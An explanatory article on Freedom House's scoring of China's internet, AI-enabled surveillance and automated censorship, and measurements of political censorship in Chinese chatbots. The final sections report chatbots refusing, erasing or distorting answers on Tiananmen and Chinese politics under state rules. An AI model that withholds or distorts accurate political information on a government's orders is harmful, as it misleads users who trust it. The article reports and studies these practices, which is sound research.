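# Freedom House on China's AI-enabled surveillance, censorship and their export

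## Freedom House and how it scores China's internet

Freedom House is an American non-profit in Washington that campaigns for democracy and human rights and publishes yearly ratings of how free countries are. One of these, *Freedom on the Net*, rates internet freedom, and China has come last in it, alone or jointly, every year since 2015. Freedom House has also reported for years on how the ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP) uses digital technology, increasingly including artificial intelligence, to watch people and remove what they write. It calls this way of governing digital authoritarianism, and in 2018 it argued that China was spreading it abroad.

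According to Freedom House's *Our History*, the organisation began in New York in 1941 to promote American involvement in the Second World War and the fight against fascism. Eleanor Roosevelt was a central early figure, and Wendell Willkie, the Republican who ran against her husband for president in 1940, also supported it.

Freedom House's modern work came to depend heavily on US government money, though funding differs between its publications. The Star's *Myanmar and China have lowest internet freedom* (2024) gives the usual description of the organisation, "funded by the US Congress but run independently", which is roughly right for Freedom House as a whole. Freedom House says a State Department grant covered half the annual budget of *Freedom on the Net* until March 2025, while *Freedom in the World*, its older report on political rights and civil liberties, takes no government money.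 Private foundations pay for some of the rest. Grantable's *Freedom House* page, which compiles US tax filings, lists $19.4 million from 87 grantmakers between 2020 and 2025. Two foundations in George Soros's Open Society network gave about $7.1 million of that, and the National Endowment for Democracy, which itself runs mostly on money from Congress, gave another $3.4 million.

Three of its publications are most relevant to China. *Freedom on the Net*, launched in 2009, gives each country a score and a report. The *China Media Bulletin* was a monthly newsletter on Chinese censorship, surveillance and propaganda. The China Dissent Monitor, launched in 2022, is a database of protests and other acts of dissent.

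Freedom House compiles the Dissent Monitor's records itself and occasionally runs its own studies, such as a 2023 count of deleted posts on the Weibo platform. Its country reports mostly draw on other sources. The 2025 report on China cites the Committee to Protect Journalists, the New York Times, Reuters, academic network researchers and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content. Freedom House selects the material for these reports and expresses its judgement as a numerical score.

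### How the index works

Each edition covers June through the following May, which Freedom House calls the coverage period. Freedom House released the latest edition, for June 2025 to May 2026, on 22 October 2026.

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* sets out 21 questions in three groups. Obstacles to access, worth up to 25 points, covers infrastructure, prices, shutdowns and the market for internet service. Limits on content, worth 35, covers blocking, forced deletion, self-censorship, manipulation of information and the room people have to organise online. Violations of user rights, worth 40, covers laws, arrests, anonymity, surveillance, violence and hacking. Single questions carry between three and six points, and more points mean more freedom. The points add up to a total between 0 and 100. A country with 70 or more is Free, one with 40 to 69 is Partly Free, and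 one with 39 or fewer is Not Free. (Before 2019 the scale ran the other way, so a high number in an old edition is a bad result.)

Scorers consider nearly 100 subquestions. Under the question on state surveillance, for instance, one subquestion is whether authorities can routinely intercept private messages, and another is whether an independent judiciary holds those authorities to account. No formula converts the answers into points. Freedom House refers to "established coding guidelines", but the public checklist has no rule for choosing between a score of one and a score of zero.

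Until 2024, Freedom House invited at least one outside researcher or organisation per country to write the report and propose draft scores. The researchers then met by region to criticise and adjust one another's drafts, and Freedom House staff made a final review so that a given score meant about the same in every country. Freedom House counted more than 70 such researchers for 65 countries in the *Acknowledgements* for its 2020 edition. For 2025 it shortened the process, citing budget constraints. Staff did the research and reviewed the scores, and consulted independent experts on the scores of most countries.

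### China's nine points

Freedom House's 2025 *China* report gives the country 9 points out of 100, with 7 out of 25 for access, 2 out of 35 for content and 0 out of 40 for user rights. China scored above zero on only five of the 21 questions.

| Question | China, 2025 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, speed and quality of connections | 5 | 6 |
| Price and reach of access | 1 | 3 |
| Government control of infrastructure to restrict connections | 1 | 6 |
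| Diversity and reliability of online information | 1 | 4 |
| Ability to organise and campaign online | 1 | 6 |
| The other 16 questions together | 0 | 75 |
| Total | 9 | 100 |

More than half of China's total score therefore comes from good broadband. Freedom House explained this mark in its fuller report from the year before, where it counted 1.09 billion internet users and cited a median mobile download speed of about 136 megabits per second. It withheld the sixth point, probably because filtering slows anything loaded from abroad. China scores low on control of infrastructure because all traffic with the outside world passes through gateways under a government ministry. Those gateways are the foundation of the Great Firewall, the informal name for the system that filters traffic between China and the global internet.

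The two points for content reflect what remains of an open internet. Tens of millions of people still get round the filters with virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's traffic and send it through a server elsewhere. Online protest also occasionally works. In July 2024, a campaign by investors, online and in the streets, led the central government to soften a policy that would have cost the investors money.

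China scores zero on every other question. Freedom House's checklist now includes subquestions on whether a state uses AI for online surveillance without proper oversight, whether it buys technology to automate censorship, whether the law forces generative AI systems (those that produce text or images) to restrict content, and whether officials use automated systems to spread favoured narratives. All four fall under questions on which China already scores zero, as do the questions on companies' collection of user data and on forced deletion. Its total would therefore stay at 9 even if it doubled its use of AI for any of these purposes.

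In the 2023 edition, for example, Freedom House described China's first controls on chatbots, which regulators introduced during the coverage period. China's score fell from 10 to 9 that year, but it lost the point on the diversity of internet service providers, because of the state's control of the telecoms market.

*Freedom on the Net* has a floor because it gives no negative marks. *Freedom in the World* also gives China 9 out of 100, but that total includes minus 2 out of 40 for political rights. The *Freedom on the Net* score of 9 is a fair summary of how little freedom Chinese users have, but it is close to useless for judging whether surveillance is growing. That requires reading the text of the reports and the underlying evidence.

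### Last place, and who shares it

China alone ranked last for nine years through 2023, when Myanmar scored one point higher. In 2024 Myanmar lost that point after its military government cracked down on VPNs, and the two countries tied at 9. Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar's internet now as restrictive as China's* noted that the 2024 edition covers 72 countries with 87 percent of the world's internet users. North Korea is not one of them, so "worst in the world" means worst among the countries Freedom House assesses.

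China and Myanmar remained tied in 2025, when Freedom House's *Myanmar freedom on the net 2025* (2025) again gave Myanmar 9 points. Radio Farda (2026) reported that Iran joined them in 2026, falling from 13 to 9. Freedom House's *China* profile shows that China stayed at 9 out of 100 in 2026, with the same component scores of 7, 2 and 0 as the year before.

The total score is a sum of 21 marks, so countries with equal totals can have very different conditions online. Iran's score fell because its authorities cut most of the population off from the internet for about 88 days from February 2026, the longest nationwide shutdown that Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, could find in the index's sixteen years. The Chinese government rarely needs to do that. In 2009 it cut off Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live, for ten months, but it has since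 relied more on filtering, deletion and arrest, which leave the economy online. China's approach is more interesting for the study of AI because it depends on sorting a huge flow of speech instead of stopping it.

The score covers Xinjiang but also leaves out Hong Kong and Tibet. Freedom House assesses both separately in *Freedom in the World*, and it excludes them from the China report in *Freedom on the Net* because, it says, conditions there differ significantly from those in the rest of the country. However, the 2023 report includes censorship and arrests after lockdowns in Tibet in its evidence on China.

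### What the 2025 aid freeze did

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that froze US foreign assistance. Freedom House writes that the freeze eventually ended more than 80 percent of its programmes and activities and forced it to lay off a large part of its staff. Its work on China shrank in several ways over the next two years, though Freedom House links some of these reductions to the freeze much more firmly than others.

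The clearest case is the China Dissent Monitor. Freedom House says outright that the loss of US funding took the database's website offline for several months, until individual donors paid for a relaunch on 11 June 2025.

Freedom House says it abridged its 2025 report on China "due to ongoing budget constraints". Elsewhere it says that in March 2025 the State Department ended the grant that paid for half of *Freedom on the Net*, which probably explains those constraints. The abridged report lists six developments and gives a table of scores, but it lacks the written reasons that the 2024 edition gave for each answer. To learn why China got zero out of six for surveillance in 2025, a reader has to look up the 2024 report. *Freedom on the Net* still covered 72 countries in 2025, and Kian Vesteinsson, one of its authors, credited outside researchers for that when speaking to Tech Policy Press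 for *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*.

In 2026 the number of countries covered fell to 38. Vesteinsson writes only that Freedom House "paused coverage of 34 countries" and chose the rest to keep a range of regions, regimes and types of control. An appeal for donations follows. Freedom House does not say why it paused coverage, but the obvious explanation is that losing the grant left it short of money. China's rank is also a little less informative now, since it is joint last of 38 countries.

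It is less clear whether the freeze ended the newsletter. The last issue on Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* page is dated 31 January 2025, eleven days after the order, and the page now describes the *Bulletin* in the past tense. A general banner about the freeze runs across the top, but Freedom House's account of the projects that the freeze ended or damaged does not mention the *Bulletin*. The timing makes the freeze a likely cause, but the evidence does not establish it. The newsletter stopped in the month when the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became world news, and its final issue covered censorship in DeepSeek, among other subjects.

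### Objections to the ratings

Because Freedom House got most of its money from the US government, readers may reasonably worry about whether it can rate a rival of the United States fairly. Its own fundraising does little to ease that worry. In its appeal after the freeze, it described the Dissent Monitor as a help to "policymakers and the intelligence community" and presented its projects as supporting American security.

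The scores show less sign of the funder's influence. The United States received 73 points in 2026, three above the line for Partly Free, and Vesteinsson criticised federal agencies for surveillance of activists and for prosecuting online journalists. In *Freedom Is Not Free License* (2020), one of the harshest attacks on the index, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, complained that the method penalised countries like the United States. It urged the State Department to stop paying for the index unless Freedom House changed the method. The grant later ended, and China's total stayed the same in both editions that followed. That gives no sign that the money had been holding China's score down, though it is a weak test, because the same organisation was scoring and most of China's marks could go no lower. If funding has an effect, it is more likely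 to be on the choice of subjects and the tone.

ITIF also charged that the index is opaque and ideologically biased, and that it mixes past infringements with current practice. The last criticism has some merit for China. The 2024 edition covers June 2023 to May 2024, but under the question on government control of connections, its three dated examples of people losing access all predate that period: the Xinjiang shutdown of 2009, an activist's family in February 2023, and neighbourhoods in Yunnan Province in late May 2023. The 2025 report does better, citing a journalist whom the authorities disconnected in August 2024. The point China lost in 2023 raises a similar doubt. Freedom House attributes the loss to the state monopoly in telecoms and the obstacles facing private companies, but the text under the question mostly gives market shares and rules on internet cafés, and nothing in it looks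 like a new event of that year. The scorers may have judged an existing situation more harshly.

Most academic work on bias deals with *Freedom in the World*. In a 2016 article, the political scientist Nils Steiner compared Freedom House's ratings with other democracy indices. He found strong evidence that Freedom House had favoured US allies before 1988, and weaker and less consistent evidence for later years. His finding is a reason for caution, but it does not apply directly to a different index with different questions, begun two decades later.

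Even if bias had made the scorers one point too harsh on each of the 21 questions, China's corrected total would be 30, still ten points short of Partly Free. Other organisations, using their own methods, reach similar results. Reporters Without Borders, for example, ranked China 178th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025. China's exact rank in Freedom House's scoring is less certain. Single points of judgement decide whether it is last alone or level with Myanmar and Iran, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from that rank.

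The Chinese government rejects Freedom House altogether and blocks its website. In December 2019, after the United States passed a law in support of the Hong Kong protesters, the foreign ministry announced sanctions on Freedom House and four other American organisations, accusing them of inciting violence in the city. In August 2020 it imposed sanctions on eleven Americans, including Michael Abramowitz, then Freedom House's president. These accusations concern Freedom House's conduct in Hong Kong, which the China score does not cover, so they do not bear on the 21 answers. Some of the evidence for those answers comes from the Chinese state. The figures for internet users are official, and the 2025 report cites the CAC's count of over a million items that platforms took down during one clean-up campaign around that year's Spring Festival.

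## Surveillance and automated censorship inside China

Freedom House gave its fullest account of Chinese surveillance in its 2024 report on the country. Evidence from several of the report's questions together describes how the state ties accounts and phones to legal identities, collects data from cameras, phones and apps, merges the data in police databases and uses it against particular people. AI matters a great deal in some of these steps and hardly at all in others. Much of the evidence dates from 2019 to 2022, and later scores do not help update it because China's score for surveillance was already zero.

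### Names behind accounts

Legislation from 2012 and rules from 2017 require Chinese web companies to register users under their real names and national ID numbers. Buyers of SIM cards must register too, and since December 2019 anyone signing up for a mobile service has had to undergo a face scan. In December 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China told internet providers to stop serving people who had not proved their identity.

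AI plays a small part in identifying who wrote a post. Face-recognition software can check that the person at the counter matches the photograph on the ID card, which makes it harder to register with somebody else's papers. After that, identifying the writer requires only a table linking accounts to phone numbers and phone numbers to ID numbers, which any office database can hold.

The newest part of the system is a national online ID. Freedom House reports that the CAC and the police ministry issued rules for the ID in May 2025, which took effect in July, though major platforms had adopted it after a draft of the rules appeared a year earlier. Users give official documents to a state service, which confirms their identity to platforms, so the platforms no longer need to see the documents. The government says this protects privacy. Rights activists say it increases state control and undermines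 anonymity. Censors removed criticism of the ID from social media.

Both descriptions could be accurate. With the online ID, companies learn less about their users, but the state can more easily link one person's accounts across many platforms without asking each company. Police could already get the same information from the companies, so the online ID probably speeds up identification more than it expands what police can find out.

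### Cameras, phones and apps

ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, found that a third of Chinese counties bought surveillance equipment in 2019 alone. According to Freedom House, the purchases included cameras with facial recognition, databases for images and personal information, and Wi-Fi sniffers, which monitor internet traffic. Much of the equipment connects to Project Sharp Eyes, a programme that aims to put all key public spaces in China under video surveillance. ChinaFile's figure is good evidence of how many local governments were buying equipment, but it is little help in judging how well the equipment worked, and it is now seven years old.

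AI makes the biggest difference in camera surveillance. Without it, people have to watch the footage, and no police force has enough officers to watch millions of cameras. Facial recognition turns each face into a set of numbers that a computer can compare with stored photographs, so police can search recorded video for one person.

Identifying people through their phones takes much less computation. In June 2022 an investigation cited by Freedom House found that police were seeking Wi-Fi sniffers and IMSI-catchers, which imitate a mobile phone mast so that nearby phones transmit their SIM cards' identity numbers. Every SIM card has a registered owner, so police can use the number to find that person's name. Police also wanted to learn people's social media handles and whether they had downloaded apps that the authorities considered problematic.

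The government also gets data from companies. Internet providers must keep user information for 60 days and hand it over on request, without a judge's approval. A 2018 rule lets security officials enter the premises of internet companies and copy whatever they think important to cybersecurity. China has had a general privacy law since 2021, but it exempts government agencies.

Police have punished people for apparently private conversations, particularly on WeChat, the messaging app that most of the country relies on. Freedom House concludes from this that investigators have unrestricted access to messages on some popular platforms. The inference is reasonable, although an informer in a chat group or a confiscated phone could explain some of the cases.

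Some apps send users' data directly to the state. During the pandemic, regional officials worked with the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent on "health code" apps, some of which sent data to police automatically. In Tibet, Inner Mongolia and elsewhere, the authorities made people install an anti-fraud app that tracks personal information. In one case, police contacted a user about visits to foreign news sites.

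### Joining the records

Freedom House writes that the Chinese government has moved, with the help of private companies, towards combining information about individuals, including their online activities. Combining separate records makes them much more useful to police.

In July 2022, hackers claimed to have broken into a Shanghai police database with records on one billion Chinese citizens, reportedly including names, addresses, national ID numbers and criminal records. A media outlet contacted a few of the people listed and confirmed that their records were genuine, but this did not confirm the number of people in the database. Keeping such records does not require AI. Machine learning becomes relevant when police want to search images or pick out people not yet named as suspects.

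Police have gone furthest with this in Xinjiang. In December 2020 Human Rights Watch concluded from a leaked list of Uyghur detainees that the authorities had used "big data" technology to detain Muslims arbitrarily. That term can mean a model that learns patterns from past cases or a fixed rule that searches combined records for anyone who did a certain thing. Fixed rules could cause much of the harm, since the authorities there punish people for very ordinary behaviour. Freedom House mentions Uyghurs targeted for talking to relatives abroad on WeChat, and a student sentenced to 13 years in prison in 2017 after using a VPN and viewing "illegal information". A simple search could find people like these if the records existed.

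The use of AI is clearer in camera surveillance. IPVM, a trade publication on surveillance technology, analysed leaked Xinjiang police data in 2021 and found that police systematically used cameras from the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision to watch Uyghurs. In May 2024 it reported similar monitoring of Uyghurs outside Xinjiang. Uyghurs are a small minority in the rest of China, so cameras there can single them out only if software matches faces against a list of known people or sorts faces by apparent ethnicity. Sorting by ethnicity is arguably worse, because it puts people under suspicion without any record of what they have done.

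The research groups Tibet Watch and Turquoise Roof reported in February 2024 that police in Tibet were using a big-data system built on technology from the American company Oracle. The authorities often extend methods from one region to others, and Freedom House calls Xinjiang a particularly important testing ground.

It is hard to say how much of the repression in Xinjiang depended on these systems. Freedom House cites estimates that the authorities had held about a million people in re-education camps as of 2018, and official data showed that some 500,000 Uyghurs had received formal prison sentences by 2023. Detention on this scale also required many police officers, guards and compliant courts.

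### Tracing the protesters of 2022

The clearest example of surveillance leading to arrests outside the minority regions came in late 2022. In November, a fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and anger over long pandemic lockdowns turned into protests across the country. These became known as the White Paper protests because participants held up blank sheets of paper. Freedom House reports that the authorities then used mobile phone data and surveillance cameras to identify and arrest protesters.

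Phone data would have been enough to identify many of these protesters. Location records show which phones were near a protest, and SIM registration links those phones to their owners' names. Facial recognition would matter more for people who had left their phones at home. No published figures show how many arrests came from each method.

Figures on punishment show that speaking online is dangerous, but they don't show how police found the speakers either. An anonymous activist's list contains more than 2,500 criminal prosecutions for expression between 2013 and 2024. Freedom House checked the list and found that most of the prosecutions were for online speech. At least 28 percent of the online dissent cases that the China Dissent Monitor recorded from 2022 to August 2024 led to some form of repression, including 20 detentions or arrests.

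Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, could change this work by reading and summarising far more text than officers can, but there is still little public evidence of such use. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes two developments from September 2026. The American company Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, based in China and aligned with its government, that had misused its Claude models from December 2025. Hong Kong also announced plans for an AI-powered "City Brain", which Human Rights in China fears will help the authorities monitor politically sensitive people. The Anthropic case suggests that people working for Chinese state interests find language models useful for intelligence work, but it does not establish that ordinary police stations use them. The Hong Kong system is still a plan.

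*The Party's AI* (2025) describes the spread of AI through Chinese policing, courts and prisons. Its publisher, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, is a think tank partly funded by the Australian defence department. The report also describes efforts to build language models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. These models could help the authorities overcome a shortage of police officers and censors who read those languages.

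### How platforms censor

Chinese platforms do much of the state's censoring themselves, because the state punishes them if they do too little. Freedom House lists fines, suspension, closure and criminal prosecution of staff among the possible penalties. In January 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced that it had penalised companies including Baidu, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), Weibo and WeChat for failing to censor enough. The rules are vague, the authorities keep their lists of forbidden sites secret, and nobody can challenge a directive in court. A company that is unsure about a post therefore has good reason to remove it.

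In December 2022 the CAC introduced rules that require companies to review all social media posts before publication. No workforce could read every post on a large platform in time, so in practice companies have to use software.

The simplest software checks posts against a list of forbidden phrases. According to a leaked CAC list, censors had blocked 35,467 phrases linked to President Xi Jinping since 2016. List-matching is fast and takes little computing power, and it is not AI in any interesting sense. People can easily evade it by writing "zf" for *zhengfu* (government), replacing a banned word with one that sounds the same, or putting their text in a picture.

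Machine learning is meant to catch these evasions. A classifier, a program trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable posts, estimates which group a new post belongs to even if it contains no listed phrase. Image recognition does the same for pictures. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in August 2018 that WeChat was filtering images. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that major platforms adopted such tools because manual review could not keep up. The essay argues a case using other people's research and reported incidents.

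One incident shows how far censorship reaches into private messages. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about "immortality". The message stayed visible on the sender's computer but vanished from their phone, and the colleague never received it. A second user tried the phrase and got the same result. Either AI or a new entry in a phrase list could explain this, and it is often hard to tell from outside whether censorship relies on AI.

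Platforms can also hide a post without deleting it, which is useful to censors because a writer whose post reaches almost nobody may never notice any interference. CAC rules in force since March 2022 require recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees next, to remove "illegal and undesirable content", follow "mainstream values" and promote "positive energy". The same rules also give consumers some real protection, by making companies disclose more about their algorithms and let users turn recommendations off.

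Small companies face the same liability as large ones but have less money to meet it, which has created a market for censorship as a service. Freedom House names Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the party newspaper *People's Daily* as leaders in systems that deliberately target political content. They sell these systems to other Chinese companies and to some clients abroad. This market may matter more politically than any one platform's software, because a start-up can now buy a system that applies a large company's judgement of what is forbidden.

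### Where the software falls short

In Law's account, AI systems scan posts first, and human reviewers still make the final judgement on ambiguous ones. *The Party's AI* gives a similar description. During the protests of 2022, the government ordered social media companies to hire more censors, which suggests that software alone was not enough.

Law attributes the continuing need for human censors to what scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". The more a state represses speech, the more people censor themselves or write in code, which leaves fewer clear examples of dissent for training classifiers. Censors could add political posts from foreign platforms such as X to the training data, but people write differently there, and Law cites simulations in which such data did not make up for the shortage. "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read," Law writes. The blank sheets of paper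 that protesters held up in 2022 illustrate the problem, since nobody had thought to ban them in advance.

The argument is persuasive for something completely new, but weaker once reviewers have spotted a new code word, because each deletion then gives the software another labelled example. The problem also applies mainly to classifiers trained for this one task. A modern language model is trained on a vast range of text, including foreign text, and can apply a written instruction to a pun with few examples or none. Law hopes that human ingenuity can outpace the machine, but it may do so for only hours or days.

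In 2025, however, censors could not delete posts fast enough to keep up with fast-moving protests in Jiangyou, Sichuan Province, according to Freedom House. Residents were protesting the authorities' handling of a brutal case of school bullying.

Law also thinks cost may strain the system. A Taiwanese defence institute estimated Chinese spending on "stability maintenance", or public security, at 1,331.7 billion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. But the estimate covers all public security, and Law concedes that it is unclear whether AI has made the work cheaper.

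### Counting deletions on Weibo

Freedom House measured censorship itself in an August 2023 study published with the China Dissent Monitor. Of 4,170 Weibo posts containing language related to dissent, almost 20 percent, or roughly 800, had disappeared. The highlights of Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2023* (2023) give a slightly higher figure, stating that censors removed 22 percent of the posts that expressed dissent, out of about 4,000 analysed. The two figures are compatible if some posts used the vocabulary of dissent without expressing any and censors removed those posts less often.

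The study's strongest predictors of deletion were whether a post challenged or criticised the authorities and whether the account was verified, meaning that Weibo had confirmed who was behind it. Freedom House adds that owners of verified accounts may be less likely to write such posts. It also found that censorship had become more common in the preceding months.

The highlights do not describe how Freedom House drew the sample or how soon after publication it saved each post, and a deletion rate depends heavily on both. Posts that software blocks before publication or removes within seconds never enter the sample, so this method misses the most effective automated censorship. It also misses posts that Weibo hid from other users and posts that people decided not to write. Therefore, 20 percent is probably too low an estimate of how much dissent the system stops.

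The figure applies only to posts with dissent-related language, not to Weibo as a whole. It also does not separate deletions by software from deletions by people, so it cannot be used to measure the role of AI. About four in five of the sampled posts were still up when Freedom House checked in 2023. Chinese censorship at that time was selective, and criticism of the authorities was one of its targets.

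### What the protest counts can show

Freedom House's Dissent Monitor logged 3,704 dissent events for 2024 and 5,343 for 2025, a rise of 44 percent. *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) records 846 events for April to June 2026, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier, and attributes much of the drop to censorship. On 12 February, the Cyberspace Administration of China had ordered platforms to remove content that "incites negative feelings" or make it less visible. Freedom House's preliminary estimate is that posts about protests on Douyin from March to June were down by half compared with the year before the order.

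Freedom House's explanation is plausible but hard to prove. The Monitor gathers its cases from news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media, with some help from machine learning, so it relies partly on material that censors delete. Fewer posts could mean more censorship or fewer protests. The timing suggests censorship, and so does an earlier case. In the first quarter of 2024, Freedom House (2024) found about half as many protest posts on Douyin as in the previous quarter, yet it logged 21 percent more protests than a year earlier. But many protests generate several posts, and the Monitor can record a protest if only one of them survives, so halving the posts should cut the number of recorded protests by less than half. Some of the fall in 2026 may therefore reflect fewer protests.

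吳 (2026), in *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計*, an article for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports 948 dissent events for July to September 2026, 12 percent more than in the previous quarter but 33 percent fewer than in the same period of 2025. Workers led 44 percent of them, often over unpaid wages, and homeowners led 27 percent. The total since June 2022 is 16,845.

Most of these protests concern wages, housing or land, and few challenge Communist Party rule directly. They show that surveillance has not deterred people from protesting over their livelihoods. They are much weaker evidence about political opposition, because it carries greater risks and the Monitor cannot count people who stay silent.

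## Censorship in Chinese chatbots

Social media censors judge what users have written, but a chatbot writes new text for every user, and the company running it is responsible for all of that text. Freedom House notes that China's rules treat generative AI providers as producers of online content, which makes them subject to existing censorship regulations. Companies can control their chatbots' answers by choosing the text a model learns from, tuning the model later, or adding filters to the running service.

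### Where the censorship sits

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. Text from the Chinese internet lacks much of what censors have deleted and contains a lot of state media. A user may not notice the resulting censorship, because the model gives a fluent answer that omits something or repeats an official view.

Developers then tune the model by training it further on examples of good and bad answers. The method that teaches a model not to explain how to build a bomb can also teach it not to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. A user who asks about the massacre gets a polite refusal, a change of subject or a stock official line.

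Filters are separate programs that check the question before the model answers, or the answer as it appears. A user may get an error message immediately, or see part of an answer before it disappears.

The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The download includes the effects of the training text and tuning, but not the filters, which stay on the company's servers.

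*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) measured the filters by decrypting the traffic between the researchers' browsers and five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. The researchers asked 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. The table shows how many of the 80 questions the filters blocked at least once.

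| Service (company) | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat (Baidu) | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Blocks on questions were very consistent. Every service except Baidu's blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese. Blocks on answers were erratic, probably because a model words its answer differently each time. Of the 349 questions whose answers were blocked at least once, only 29 had them blocked in all five runs.

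In one test, the researchers asked Qwen who leads China. Alibaba's server sent the browser an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, but a filter removed it, and the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content. Doubao's low numbers don't show that it answers freely, because the counts exclude the model's own refusals.

### The rules

Freedom House reports that in February 2023, before most Chinese chatbots had launched, Chinese regulators told technology firms to stop offering access to ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, and to disclose their own chatbot plans.

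The internet regulator, the CAC, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and issued them as "interim measures" in July, effective 15 August. Freedom House emphasises the requirement that generated content embody "core socialist values". *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by the political scientists Pan and Xu (2026), quotes Article 4, which also prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, undermines social stability or harms the nation's image. Content can violate the ban on harming the nation's image even if it is accurate.

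Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC before opening to the public. The article as Pan and Xu quote it applies to public services, though they summarise it as requiring government approval for every Chinese model before release. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

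A technical standard followed in February 2024. Freedom House reports that it bars companies from training on datasets containing "more than 5 percent of illegal and harmful information". A collection of 100 million documents could pass with five million forbidden ones, so companies cannot rely on clean training text alone.

The CAC has since pressed companies on both their data and their filters. Pan and Xu quote its report on a campaign against "abuse of AI technology" between April and July 2025. According to the report, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies improved their software for blocking politically sensitive content.

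### Freedom House's forecast of 2023

Freedom House published its main analysis of censorship in Chinese chatbots in February 2023, before any large Chinese company had opened a chatbot to the public. Sarah Cook, then Freedom House's senior adviser on China, wrote it for *Beijing's impact on AI-generated content, COVID-19 deaths, Alibaba "golden shares"* (2023), an issue of the China Media Bulletin newsletter, which ended in 2025.

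Cook's argument about training text relied on a 2021 study by Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts. They compared a language-processing algorithm trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia with one trained on Baidu Baike, a censored online encyclopedia. The Wikipedia version treated "democracy" as positive and linked it with words like "stability", while the Baike version linked it with "chaos" and rated "surveillance" and "CCP" positively. The study shows that censored text can skew an algorithm even if nobody adds a rule about politics. The effect is probably smaller in a modern chatbot, which learns from far more than one encyclopedia.

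Cook's example of deliberate intervention was ERNIE-ViLG, an image generator that Baidu launched in 2022. It would not produce pictures of Tiananmen Square or Chinese leaders, and it rejected words such as "revolution". Baidu said it had trained the system on material from around the world. Cook concluded that the developers must have added the restrictions themselves. Her conclusion is convincing, because gaps in training data would rarely cause a system to reject particular words.

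Most of her predictions proved correct. She expected censorship in Baidu's upcoming chatbot, Ernie Bot, which later refused about a third of Pan and Xu's political questions. She also expected companies' systems to differ, and the filter counts show that they do. She thought that even censored chatbots might make politically awkward slips, as they do when they give answers that then vanish from users' screens.

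Cook also asked whether the huge volume of censored Chinese text would bias chatbots made outside China, and later research suggests it does. She expected Chinese censorship to reach foreigners mainly through training text, search engines and disinformation. She did not discuss foreigners running Chinese models themselves, a route that has become at least as important.

Freedom House's later coverage was thinner. In its 2023 global report, it warned that AI would help governments "enhance and refine online censorship", according to the Taipei Times (2023). Its 2024 report on China has a short passage on chatbots, based on news stories. In one story, the founder of the chatbot ChatYuan said it would "filter certain keywords".

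The Bulletin's final issue, Freedom House's *Prominent filmmaker sentenced; DeepSeek shadowed by censorship; Associates of exiled activist questioned* (2025), covered DeepSeek in one paragraph. Journalists and users had found that the chatbot stopped mid-sentence on subjects such as Chinese leaders, erased what it had written and suggested talking about something else. This was accurate, but it described filters on DeepSeek's own service and gave little information about the model that people were downloading. The paragraph also called the 20 January release DeepSeek's first AI model, although the company had released V3 in December. The abridged 2025 report on China doesn't mention chatbots, even though it covers the period of DeepSeek's rise.

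### Pan and Xu's 145 questions

Pan and Xu provide the most detailed published measurements. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They put each question to four Chinese and five American models, generally in 100 separate conversations.

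| Model | Country | Refusals to questions in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10% |
| Five Llama and GPT models (2023–2025) | United States | 0–2.8% |

Pan and Xu counted short replies containing phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know" as refusals, so some of these refusals may reflect a real lack of knowledge. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports the same problem in a different test, where some apparent refusals occurred only because the model lacked information about a politician. However, lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

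Error rates differed less consistently between the Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22 percent of the time, against 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. But the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was 8.3 percent, within the American range.

One Chinese model wrongly described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Other answers left out the main point. For example, one explained Chinese internet policy without mentioning the Great Firewall. Such answers can do more harm than refusals, because a reader who doesn't know the subject has no reason to look elsewhere.

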